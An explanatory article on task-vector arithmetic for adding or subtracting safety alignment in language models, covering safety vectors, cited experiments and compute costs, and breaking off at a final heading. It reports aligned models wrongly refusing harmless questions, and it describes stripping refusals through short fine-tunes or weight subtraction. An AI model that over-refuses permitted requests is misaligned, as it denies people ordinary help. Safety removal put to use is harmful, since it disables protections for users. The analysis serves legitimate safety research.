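# Task-vector arithmetic for removing or restoring safety alignment in language models

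## What is a task vector?

A task vector is a neural network's weights after a stage of training minus its weights before that stage. Task-vector arithmetic means adding task vectors to a model's weights, or subtracting them, to change how the model behaves without further training. Researchers first tried it on image classifiers and small language models, and have since applied it to safety training, which makes chatbots refuse harmful requests. Subtracting the task vector for safety training should weaken a model's refusals, and adding it to a model that has lost its refusals should restore them.

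### Weights, checkpoints and stages of training

A language model is a function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next word. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers. A model of modest size has several billion of them. Training changes the weights in many small steps that lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one stage of training. Some developers publish checkpoints for anyone to download. Outside researchers need these to study task vectors, because computing a task vector requires subtracting one set of weights from another.

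Developers build today's language models in two main stages, as Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues explain in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025). In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful ones. In post-training, developers train the model on example answers and then use reinforcement learning to reward the kind of answer people prefer. This produces an aligned model, which follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Many users then train the aligned model further, for example on legal documents or a particular language. The resulting fine-tuned model is often less safe than the aligned model.

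Each of these stages has its own task vector. The task vector for the whole alignment stage is the aligned model's weights minus the base model's. It reflects both instruction-following and safety, because the model learned both in that stage. A safety vector is a narrower difference that should reflect only safety behaviour. To get one, researchers usually train a copy of the aligned model to remove its safety behaviour, then subtract the weights of this unaligned copy from those of the aligned model.

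### The edit rule

Write $\theta$ for the full list of a model's weights. The task vector is

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}$$

and the edit rule is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,\tau$$

where $\lambda$, the scaling coefficient, sets how far the edit goes. A positive coefficient adds the vector and a negative one subtracts it. If $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the model from which the training started, a coefficient of 1 reproduces the trained model exactly and a coefficient of 0.5 stops halfway. Nothing in the rule requires $\theta_{\text{old}}$ to be that model, though, and repairing a fine-tuned model means adding the vector to a different one.

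Three weights are enough to show the procedure:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Aligned model | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Aligned-minus-base difference | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuned model plus half the difference | 1.4 | 1.75 | 0.9 |

Fine-tuning had lowered weight 1 from 1.4 to 1.2 and raised weight 2 from 1.7 to 1.9, moving both part of the way back to their values in the base model. It had also raised weight 3 from 0.5 to 0.9, a change that the new task presumably needed. Adding half the difference returns weight 1 to its aligned value and brings weight 2 to within 0.05 of its aligned value. Weight 3 keeps its new value because alignment never changed it. The choice of coefficient matters, because adding the full difference would give (1.6, 1.6, 0.9) and overshoot the aligned values of weights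 1 and 2. In real models, alignment and fine-tuning change many of the same weights, so an edit that repairs safety can also undo some of what the model learned in fine-tuning.

### The first experiments

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the method and its name in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They had no formula for the scaling coefficient, so they tried a range of values between 0 and 1 and kept the one that did best on held-out data. This search takes little compute because each trial needs only one addition and a round of testing. The edited model is the same size as the original and runs no slower.

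Their experiment closest to safety used GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model with no alignment training. They trained it on online comments with high toxicity scores, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original GPT-2 Large. Each model wrote a thousand texts from an opening phrase chosen to elicit toxic text. An automatic classifier labeled 57% of the texts toxic for the model trained on toxic comments, 4.8% for the original and 0.8% for the edited model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 16.4 in the original to 16.9 in the edited model on Wikipedia articles. The rise was small partly because the team reported the largest coefficient that kept perplexity within half a point of the original. The result therefore shows how much toxicity they could remove within that limit on lost fluency.

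As a control, adding a random vector with the same magnitude as the task vector in every layer left toxicity at 4.8% and perplexity at 16.4. The reduction in toxicity from subtraction therefore depended on the direction of the edit, not merely on disturbing the weights. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at predicting toxic comments, eliminated toxic outputs but made the model unusable, with perplexity above ten billion. Training on non-toxic comments, the obvious alternative, reduced toxicity to 1.8% with a perplexity of 17.2, and both figures were worse than with subtraction.

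The effect was weaker in smaller models. Toxic outputs fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. But a random vector alone lowered GPT-2 Small's rate to 3.2%, and the remaining difference is seven texts in a thousand, which could easily be due to chance. Ilharco and colleagues also found, on image tasks, that subtraction works worst where fine-tuning had improved the model least. A model that already shows a behaviour strongly changes little with more training in it, and they suspect that the vector then gives no clear direction to reverse. GPT-2 Large was a favourable case, because fine-tuning raised its toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. In later tests on OPT, Falcon and Llama-2 models in *UniDetox* (2025), subtracting toxicity vectors removed less toxicity than a rival method and gave less consistent results.

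Adding the task vectors of two image-classification tasks produced a single model with, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialist models. The best model built from all eight tasks kept 91.2%. For pairs of language tasks on T5, a Google text model, the figure was 96.7%. Results like these made task arithmetic a standard technique for model merging, which combines several models' weights without training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists safety alignment among the applications of merging.

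The gains from merging are modest on more recent models. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged up to twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Plain task arithmetic was the only one of six merging methods that reliably improved on the starting model, and the improvement was generally under 1%. However, they were seeking a general improvement from models with conflicting purposes, which is harder than restoring one behaviour that the model used to have, as a safety vector does.

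### Why architecture and ancestry matter

Subtraction works entry by entry, so every weight in one checkpoint must have a corresponding weight in the other. This requires the two models to share an architecture, with the same number of layers, the same layer widths, and the same arrangement of parts. A task vector from a model with 8 billion weights therefore can't be added to a model with 3 billion.

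A task vector from one network needs more than matching weight shapes to work in another. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes, as Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues explain in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025). Two networks trained separately can therefore have the same feature in different places, in which case a change suited to unit 12 of one network is applied to an unrelated unit in the other.

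Rinaldi and colleagues measured the damage on two versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text. The versions had the same architecture but were trained on different data. The receiving version read house-number digits with 46% accuracy, and adding a digit-reading vector from the other version lowered that by 22 points. When the researchers first reordered the vector's entries to match the receiving model's units, adding it raised accuracy by 3.6 points. Fine-tuning the source model directly had given well over 95%, so the reordering mainly prevented harm and transferred little of the skill.

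Two models that descend from one checkpoint mostly avoid this problem, because they begin with their units in the same order and fine-tuning usually moves the weights too little to change that order. They also tend to be linearly connected. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) defines two models as linearly connected when the loss stays low all along the straight line between them, where each model is a point whose coordinates are its weights. Even a short shared history can be enough, since *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) cites a finding by Jonathan Frankle and colleagues that image networks that share only their first rounds of training end up linearly connected. An edit with a scaling coefficient moves a model along a straight line, so it is safer where such lines do not cross regions of high loss.

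Models can be more or less closely related. Lin and colleagues subtracted the weights of Meta's base Llama 3.0 8B from those of its aligned version, then added the difference to the base model of its successor, Llama 3.1 8B. The score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, rose from 36.4 to 83.3, above the 80.5 of Meta's aligned Llama 3.1. On grade-school mathematics, the edited model scored 79.8, below the 86.5 of Meta's aligned model. None of their six benchmarks measured refusals.

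They then tested when such transfers fail. They took five checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, fine-tuned each on the same mathematics data, and applied the resulting vectors to the other checkpoints. One late checkpoint scored 64.5% on grade-school math problems before any fine-tuning. Adding a vector from a much earlier checkpoint lowered the score to 27.5%, while adding one from a nearer checkpoint raised it to 68.6%. Fine-tuning the late checkpoint directly gave 75.7%. So a transfer can fail even between checkpoints from the same training run, and the two models have to be fairly close. This favors restoring safety to a fine-tuned model, at least when the vector comes from the aligned model that the fine-tuning started from.

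Researchers are now loosening both conditions. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) presents a method for transferring task vectors between models with the same architecture but different pre-training. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) and *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) present methods for transferring them between models of different widths.

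### Why the arithmetic works at all

It is odd that task arithmetic works, because a neural network is a highly non-linear function of its weights, and there is no general reason why adding two weight changes should add their effects on behaviour. An early guess was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network is approximately linear over that distance. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this on CLIP models by applying the same task vectors to a linear approximation of the network. On the smallest model, average accuracy after adding eight vectors was 71.4% with the original network but 57.1% with the linear approximation, so the non-linear part of the network contributed a good deal to the accuracy.

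Their own explanation is weight disentanglement. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the model's output for input $x$, let $\theta_0$ be the pre-trained weights, and let $D_t$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $t$, with task vector $\tau_t$ and scaling coefficient $\alpha_t$. A model is weight-disentangled for a set of tasks if

$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_0+\sum_{s}\alpha_s\tau_s\Big)=\begin{cases} f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x\in D_t\\ f(x;\,\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to none of the tasks.}\end{cases}$$

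Ideally, each vector changes the model's output only on its own task's inputs. Real models satisfy this only approximately. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured the interference between tasks by counting how often adding a second task's vector changes a prediction. Interference was low near the pre-trained weights and grew once the coefficients passed 1, which is a reason to keep edits small.

The property also seems to come from pre-training. When they fine-tuned networks from random weights, the smallest model learned single tasks fairly well, reaching 48.5%, but adding the vectors together left it at 5.5%, about where it had been before any training. Nearly all of this evidence concerns image models. The one test on a language model, using T5-Base on film-review sentiment and question answering, showed a similar region of low interference.

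Weight disentanglement is limited as an explanation because it comes close to restating that the arithmetic works. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) object that it describes the outcome without giving the cause. They propose that disentanglement is caused by specialisation, in which different tasks rely on separate internal features, and they prove that complete specialisation would produce it. But the proof depends on the same linear approximation that failed to explain the CLIP results, and Liu and colleagues concede that complete specialisation rarely occurs in practice. According to *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025), how the pre-training data and algorithm produce disentanglement is still an open question.

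*On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) instead explains task vectors through the training process. After one pass of plain gradient descent over the data, the task vector is exactly the negative gradient of the loss (the direction in which the loss falls fastest) multiplied by a constant. Adding several such vectors is therefore the same as taking one training step on all the tasks together. With more passes, this is only approximately true, although in the paper's image experiments the first pass largely determined the direction of later training.

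Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' definition of disentanglement fits safety poorly because it applies to tasks whose inputs do not overlap, such as classifying handwritten digits and classifying satellite photographs. A nurse and a poisoner may ask about drug doses in almost the same words, and an aligned model has to help one and refuse the other. Adding a safety vector could therefore still change a model's medical answers, even if the model were perfectly disentangled by this definition.

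## How is a safety vector obtained, and does it need any training?

Researchers have made safety vectors in three ways, each using a different subtraction. The methods differ in how much training they require first and in what the vector contains besides safety.

| Subtraction | Training needed first | What the vector contains |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model minus base model | None, if the developer has published both | Everything the model learned in alignment, including instruction-following |
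| Aligned model minus unaligned copy | A short fine-tune to make the copy | Whatever that fine-tune changed, mainly refusals |
| Safety-tuned model minus base model | Ordinary safety training | Refusals and safe answers, plus the side effects of the training |

### Aligned minus base

The simplest subtraction uses two published checkpoints, one from before alignment and one from after, and needs no training. The difference must contain whatever safety the model learned during alignment. It misses little, since alignment is the only stage at which developers explicitly teach a production model safety, as Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*.

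The drawback is that the difference contains much besides safety. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, made the same transfer from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 as Lin and colleagues, but ran a wider set of twelve benchmarks, none of which measured refusals. Adding the difference to the 8-billion-weight base model raised its IFEval score for instruction-following from 32.3 to 72.3, its score on a test of using software tools from 24.8 to 51.9, and its score on grade-school mathematics in several languages from 4.0 to 60.3. Part of this gain probably comes from answering in the expected form rather than from new ability. On grade-school mathematics in English, the 70-billion-weight base model scored only 1.3, compared with 50.0 for the 8-billion-weight base model, and adding the difference raised the larger model's score to 92.3.

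Cao and colleagues also compared the aligned-minus-base differences of several models by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The differences for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were notably similar, which they attribute to shared training data. DeepSeek trained a reasoning model from the Llama 3.1 8B base, and the similarity between its difference and Meta's was close to zero. So an aligned-minus-base difference depends on all of the alignment data, of which safety examples are only one part.

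Adding the aligned-minus-base difference to a model can transfer some safety. *Chat Vector* (2023) describes an early case with Llama 2, in which a model that had gone through further pre-training and fine-tuning suggested illegal methods in reply to a harmful request. The same model declined the request after the difference was added. The paper gives only a few worked examples and no refusal rate.

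Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, considered this difference for their repair method, RESTA, and rejected it because it encodes helpfulness as well as safety. What they wanted to subtract was a model that already followed instructions but had no safety training. Write $\theta_H$ for such a "helpful-only" model, $\theta_A$ for the aligned model and $\theta_B$ for the base model. Then

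$$\theta_A-\theta_B=(\theta_A-\theta_H)+(\theta_H-\theta_B)$$

The first bracket is the safety vector, and the second is instruction-following. A fine-tuned model usually still follows instructions, so adding the whole difference would add instruction-following again along with the missing safety.

### Aligned minus an unaligned copy

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) needed a helpful-only model to measure how much safety training reduces usefulness. They call such a model the ideal comparison, but note that developers withhold these checkpoints and that even these might not be entirely free of safety training. Base models were not a suitable substitute because they often fail to hold a coherent conversation.

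Bhardwaj and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the aligned Llama 2 7B on 100 examples to remove its safety training, then subtracted the weights of this unaligned copy from those of the original to get the safety vector. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, did the same with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using three passes over 500 examples. So few examples are enough because removing safety is far easier than teaching it.

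The copy starts from the aligned model, so the safety vector is exactly the task vector of the short fine-tune with its sign reversed. Both models can follow instructions, and that part largely cancels. With $\theta_U$ for the unaligned copy,

$$\theta_A-\theta_U=(\theta_A-\theta_H)+(\theta_H-\theta_U)$$

The second bracket is now an error term. It holds every respect in which the copy differs from a true helpful-only model.

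Researchers disagree about how large the error is. Bhardwaj and colleagues assume it is small because, in earlier work by two of them, a model kept its general usefulness after losing its safety. Zhou and colleagues hold that the vector also includes a part that suppresses general skills, and they designed LSSF to filter it out. The short fine-tune and its reverse can both damage these skills, because the aligned model's weights already suit them and a move in either direction can do harm. *EnchTable* (2025) likewise finds plain task arithmetic limited in stability and generalization, and constrains the short fine-tune to try to get a purer vector.

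The vector may also be incomplete. A fine-tune can stop a model from refusing without reversing every weight change made by safety training, and the vector omits the changes that remain. The aligned-minus-base difference is instead too broad, because it includes all the changes from safety training and many others.

Even a perfect unaligned copy would not give a vector free of side effects, because safety training itself can make a model less helpful on harmless questions. Yoon and colleagues compared four aligned models, with 27 to 72 billion weights, against unaligned copies on harmless questions that sound dangerous. The aligned models refused some of these questions, and where both versions answered, safety training tended to make the answers less informative. A vector that restored the developer's safety training exactly would also restore these effects.

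### Safety-tuned minus base

A third approach starts from the base model and doesn't require making an unsafe model. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen base models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, on questions paired with answers labeled "safe", then subtracted the original base weights from the fine-tuned ones. They wanted the difference to capture harmlessness and refusal without the general instruction-following that full alignment adds. This can't fully separate the two, because a base model trained on questions and answers also learns to answer questions. For comparison, they also subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version. In later tests, they found that neither difference was specific to safety.

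Safety training can also damage a model's other abilities, and subtraction includes that damage in the vector. Zhou and colleagues gave the aligned Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training. Its refusal rate on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 87% to 98%, but its IFEval score fell from 81.7 to 35.0, and its score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, fell from 68.3 to 20.0. They started from the aligned model, not the base model, but there is little reason to expect training on such narrow data to do less damage when it starts from the base model.

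One remedy is to train twice and subtract what the two runs have in common. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 to write two collections of about 18,000 documents each. One collection shows AI systems acting on the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. The other came from a nearly identical process but follows a handbook on careful work that has no ethical content. They fine-tuned the same starting model on each collection with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. If $\delta_C$ is the change from the principles and $\delta_K$ the change from the handbook, both starting at $\theta_0$, then

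$$(\theta_0+\delta_C)-(\theta_0+\delta_K)=\delta_C-\delta_K$$

and anything that both collections taught, such as tone and format, should cancel.

The main experiments, on the 4-billion-weight Qwen3.5, included attacks that work up to a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Training on the principles alone raised the share of these attacks that the model resisted by about 15 percentage points, and subtracting the handbook run raised it by about 30. The handbook run by itself had made the model easier to attack, consistent with the wider finding that harmless fine-tuning erodes safety. Subtracting it may also have helped for that reason. The subtraction also increased refusals on tests made of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points and caused some loss of skill in coding and tool use.

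### Does the method avoid gradient training?

These methods are often described as free in the papers that present them. Bhardwaj and colleagues call RESTA a "no-cost" solution, and the full title of Cao and colleagues' paper contains the phrase "at Zero Cost". Cao and colleagues did no training, since they only added and subtracted published checkpoints. RESTA avoids training only once the safety vector exists, because the unaligned copy used to obtain the vector has to be made by ordinary gradient training. Making a safety-tuned model also requires such training.

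Reusing a finished safety vector requires no training. Bhardwaj and colleagues made one vector for models fine-tuned with LoRA and another for models with all their weights fine-tuned. They then added each vector, unaltered, to five versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned on Chinese, Hindi, English, code and mathematics. For the three model families with available base checkpoints, Lowet and Kurzeja trained their vectors on the base model and transferred them to the aligned model without further training. A developer could publish a safety vector with each new model so that others wouldn't have to make one, but people could just as easily subtract the vector to weaken the model's safety alignment.

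It is less certain how widely one vector can be used. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) compares LoRA fine-tunes for several subject areas, each trained once on the subject alone and once with safety data mixed in. The difference between the two is the correction that makes that model safe. Corrections for different subjects had a cosine similarity of only 0.028, compared with 0.207 between a fine-tune and its own safer counterpart. The low figure shows that training finds a different correction each time, but it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that no fixed direction can make an arbitrary fine-tune safe, because quite different changes to the weights can have similar effects on behaviour. Bhardwaj and colleagues' vectors lowered the harmful-response rate in all five of their subject areas.

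Making an unaligned copy usually requires gradient training, but Yoon and colleagues used copies produced by a direct calculation on the weights. They preferred these because fine-tuning brings in new data, whose quality would affect the comparison. They acknowledge reports that such copies can lose some general ability. They used the copies to measure the drawbacks of safety alignment, not to build safety vectors, so it is unknown how well a vector made this way would repair a fine-tuned model.

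None of the three subtractions supplies the scaling coefficient. Bhardwaj and colleagues' own account of the repair shows why this matters. Suppose that fine-tuning added a useful change $\delta_{\text{task}}$ to the aligned model and took away some amount $c$ of the safety vector $v$. Adding the vector back with coefficient $\lambda$ gives

$$\theta_A+\delta_{\text{task}}-c\,v+\lambda\,v=\theta_A+\delta_{\text{task}}-(c-\lambda)\,v$$

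The repair is exact when $\lambda=c$. Nobody knows $c$ in advance, and it varies from one fine-tuned model to the next.

In practice, people try several values for the coefficient. Bhardwaj and colleagues used 0.5 throughout but say that users can tune it for each task. When they varied it for the Chinese model, task performance stayed close to the original up to a coefficient of about 1, while safety rose to the level of the aligned Llama 2. Zhou and colleagues' filtered version has two settings instead of one. Lowet and Kurzeja treat 1 as the natural value because they trained each part at that strength, and they suggest that a company could raise it during a conversation that looks suspicious. Testing a value requires no gradients, only running the model on harmful questions and on its own task.

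### What each step costs

The cost of training depends on the size of the model and the amount of text, which developers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) gives a common approximation for the number of arithmetic operations:

$$C\approx 6\,P\,D$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in training. Running a model without training it takes about a third as many operations per token. The table applies these rules to a model with 8 billion weights, assuming 300 tokens for each training example and for each test question with its answer.

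| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract, scale and add | 3 × 8 billion weights | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Short fine-tune (500 examples, three passes) | 6 × 8 billion × 450,000 tokens | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Test ten coefficients on 550 questions | 2 × 8 billion × 1.65 million tokens | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Two runs of 45 million tokens, as in Lowet and Kurzeja | 6 × 8 billion × 90 million tokens | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
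| Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion tokens | 7 × 10²³ |

The arithmetic takes so little computation that loading the checkpoints into memory is likely to take longer. The short fine-tune needs almost a million times as many operations, so calling the method training-free leaves out nearly all of the computation needed to make the vector. Testing ten coefficients takes about as many operations as the fine-tune, not counting those of the second model that judges the answers. The figure for Lowet and Kurzeja's approach is a rough estimate, because LoRA takes somewhat fewer operations than the formula gives, but the total omits writing the documents and the 16 trials they ran to choose their training settings.

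All of these amounts of compute are tiny compared with pre-training, which matters for rules based on how much compute a modification uses. Under the European Commission's indicative test, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, the threshold would be about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, roughly ten million times the compute needed for the fine-tune that removes its safety alignment.

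## What does subtracting the aligned-minus-base difference do?

Subtracting part of the aligned-minus-base difference moves an aligned model towards its base model, and subtracting all of it gives the base model exactly. With $\theta_A$ for the aligned model, $\theta_B$ for the base model and $\lambda$ for the fraction subtracted,

$$\theta_A-\lambda(\theta_A-\theta_B)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_A+\lambda\,\theta_B$$

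Subtracting part of the difference from the aligned model gives a weighted average of the two models. Subtracting a quarter of it, for example, mixes three parts aligned model with one part base model. Subtracting more than the full difference takes the weights past the base model. Because averaging weights is a form of model merging, most of the relevant measurements come from papers on merging.

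Subtracting the whole difference from the aligned model returns the base model, which anyone who can compute the difference already has. The base model lacks the aligned model's refusals, but it also lacks the instruction-following that makes a chatbot useful. Subtraction would matter for misuse only if subtracting part of the difference, or more than all of it, removed the refusals and kept the instruction-following.

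The algebra gives a reason to doubt that such a point exists. The difference is the sum of an instruction-following part $i=\theta_H-\theta_B$ and a safety part $s=\theta_A-\theta_H$, where $\theta_H$ is the helpful-only model. After the subtraction, the weights are

$$\theta_B+(1-\lambda)(i+s)$$

whereas the helpful-only model is $\theta_B+i$. Every point on the line has the same fraction of both parts, so the line passes through the helpful-only model only if $i$ and $s$ happen to be parallel, which is unlikely with billions of weights. Past the base model, $1-\lambda$ is negative and both parts are reversed.

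Behaviour need not change in proportion to the weights, though, so only testing can show the effect. A model that has lost a third of both parts might still follow instructions well but refuse much less often, or the other way round.

### Measurements between the two models

Papers often describe this subtraction, but few measure its effects. No published study appears to have tracked refusals, instruction-following and general skill together as the weights move from the aligned model to the base model, or to have tested a model made by subtracting more than the full difference.

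Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on refusals in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They mixed Llama 2 7B with its aligned chat version in a series of steps and gave each mixture 80 harmful requests from AdvBench. The refusal rate stayed level for some distance from the aligned model and was far lower at the base end. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found that the aligned model stays largely safe when moved a wide range of distances along the aligned-minus-base direction, so small subtractions probably remove little safety.

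The figures for the base end are less reliable. Peng and colleagues' detector looked for refusal phrases and counted every other reply as harmful, which would include a base model's incoherent rambling. When they used the aligned model's prompt format, the base model sometimes repeated the safety instructions in the prompt, and the detector wrongly counted this as a refusal. They reported no skill scores along this line.

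When researchers moved the weights of aligned models in random directions, refusals held up near the original weights and then collapsed abruptly, while scores on knowledge tests declined gradually from the start. The models still wrote fluent text after they stopped refusing. Refusals and skills can therefore fade at different rates, but the effect of moving in a random direction is a poor guide to the effect of moving toward the base model.

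Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mixed the weights of the base and aligned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and measured the skills of the resulting models. They wanted to repair calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, which alignment damages. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, the aligned Gemma 3 12B scored 39.8% and its base model 42.4%, but the aligned model's calibration error was 0.53, compared with 0.02 for the base. They mostly mixed the weights along a slightly curved path, and straight-line mixtures showed the same pattern.

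Some mixtures answered questions better than both the base and the aligned model. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, one mixture of the Llama 3.1 8B models scored 33.0%, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the aligned one. For each of the two largest Gemma models, the best mixture beat the aligned version by more than four percentage points on MMLU-Pro. However, mixtures closer to the base model were worse at following instructions. A partial subtraction can therefore preserve or even improve a model's knowledge while making it less likely to follow instructions.

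Hu and colleagues also ran two safety tests across the whole range of mixtures. Toxicity rose as the mixtures got closer to the base model, scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed about the same, and no mixture was less safe than the base model. Neither test measured how often the models refused harmful requests. The steady knowledge scores are unsurprising, since mixing two models' weights adds no new knowledge. The comparison with the base model is more useful, because it suggests that these mixtures add little danger beyond what anyone can already download. However, a mixture that is no more toxic than the base model could still follow harmful instructions more competently.

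Behaviour may not change smoothly between the aligned model and the base model. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied parts of a safety-trained model's weights into a less safe relative, for two pairs of models. They added the parts one after another in six series, and in five of these, adding another safe part sometimes lowered the number of refusals. This evidence is indirect because they copied some weights in full and left others unchanged, whereas subtraction scales the entire difference.

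In one of the two pairs, a hybrid that had regained many proper refusals also refused 11 of 30 harmless requests that the safety-trained model had wrongly refused and its relative had answered. The hybrid had therefore picked up some of the safety-trained model's mistaken refusals. Zong and colleagues conclude that proper and mistaken refusals can't be cleanly separated at that level in this family. In the other pair, the corresponding hybrid refused no harmless requests, but they had only five to test it on.

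Subtraction is much more selective when safety training is a separate stage. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) worked mostly with small models trained on an artificial language. Each input paired a task with an object, by analogy with "design a cycle" and "design a bomb", and only some pairs were unsafe. The models learned the language, then how to follow instructions, and finally to refuse the unsafe pairs. Moving the weights between the checkpoints before and after this last stage changed responses to unsafe inputs but left behaviour on safe ones essentially the same.

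In that experiment, the checkpoint before safety training is a true helpful-only model, and moving along the line reaches it. The problem with subtracting the aligned-minus-base difference is therefore that it contains more than safety training. The result may not carry over fully to chatbots, where safe and unsafe requests are harder to tell apart than in an artificial language.

### Subtracting a vector that also carries general skill

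The closest test of this problem on a larger language model concerns toxicity. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) trained the base Llama 2 7B on two collections of toxic text and subtracted the task vectors from the original model. Plain subtraction had worked well on GPT-2 Large, with little loss of fluency. It did less well on Llama 2, where the team also tested reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and question answering in several languages.

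| | Unedited model | Whole toxicity vector subtracted | Only the toxicity-specific part subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on ToxiGen | 79.1 | 73.1 | 32.1 |
| Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | 51.4 | 17.3 | 5.9 |
| Average score on four skill tests | 35.9 | 31.5 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

The last cell has two figures because the team made a separate vector from each collection of toxic text. Subtracting the whole vector reduced toxicity considerably on RealToxicityPrompts but barely on ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful statements about minority groups. It also lowered average skill by 4.4 points. The score on BBH fell from 39.0 to 30.1, while the score on grade-school mathematics hardly changed.

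Damirchi and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the vector in two:

$$\tau_{\text{toxic}}=\tau_{\text{shared}}+\tau_{\text{specific}}$$

The shared part of the toxicity vector consists of changes that also appear when the same model learns unrelated material. It was estimated by comparing the toxicity vector with the vectors of seven other fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, trained on subjects such as physics and ancient Rome. Subtracting the whole toxicity vector also reverses the shared changes, which damages general ability before the toxicity is gone. Subtracting only the part specific to toxicity avoided most of that damage, and the estimate improved as more vectors were compared.

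The paper describes the result on ToxiGen as 47% less toxicity, but that is the drop in percentage points, and the relative reduction is 59%. The decomposition was not clearly better than every alternative. A rival method that edits selected weights scored 39.9 on ToxiGen, 5.2 on RealToxicityPrompts and 34.9 on the skill tests. It removed less toxicity than the decomposition on ToxiGen and slightly more on RealToxicityPrompts, and scored about the same on the skill tests.

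Subtracting the aligned-minus-base difference should cause the same problem more severely, because alignment teaches a model most of what makes it a chatbot, while fine-tuning on toxic text teaches it little of general use. Damirchi and colleagues tested toxicity, not refusals, and an aligned model's refusals may be more closely tied to its other skills than toxicity is.

### The missing helpful-only model

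Comparing an edited model with a helpful-only version of the same released chatbot would show how close the edited model comes to having the skills without the safety behavior. Without that comparison, a researcher who sees the edited model answer badly can't easily tell whether the subtraction damaged a skill or the original model never had it. The aligned model is an imperfect standard because its safety training may already have made some answers worse.

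Such a control is hard to obtain. Yoon and colleagues point out that developers who make helpful-only models usually build them for attack testing, so they don't need them to be clean scientific controls. Outsiders can't recreate one exactly because developers keep their safety data private. A substitute trained from the base model would differ from the released model in many other ways, and training one at full scale would be extremely expensive.

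The team therefore made a smaller matched pair of models. Starting from the base Qwen3 8B, they trained both on the same 60,000 instruction examples in several languages. They then trained one on another 20,000 ordinary examples and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. Both models answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, and a judge model compared the answers. The model without safety training had a win rate of 57.9% in English and an average of 41.6% in four other languages.

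Yoon and colleagues checked these results against the larger, released Qwen3 32B, whose refusals they had removed by direct calculation. Its win rates were 57.4% in English and 47.9% in the other languages. The two methods agree closely on English but not on Chinese, where the win rate was 41.5% for the matched pair and 55.6% for the released model. They attribute this gap to the large amount of Chinese in the released model's alignment. A matched pair that researchers build themselves can therefore confirm the general pattern but still misjudge a particular released model.

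A proper test of subtraction needs a base model, a safety-trained model and a real helpful-only model with the same ancestry. The matched pair meets these requirements, but Yoon and colleagues used it only to measure the downsides of safety training.

### Can a developer prevent subtraction?

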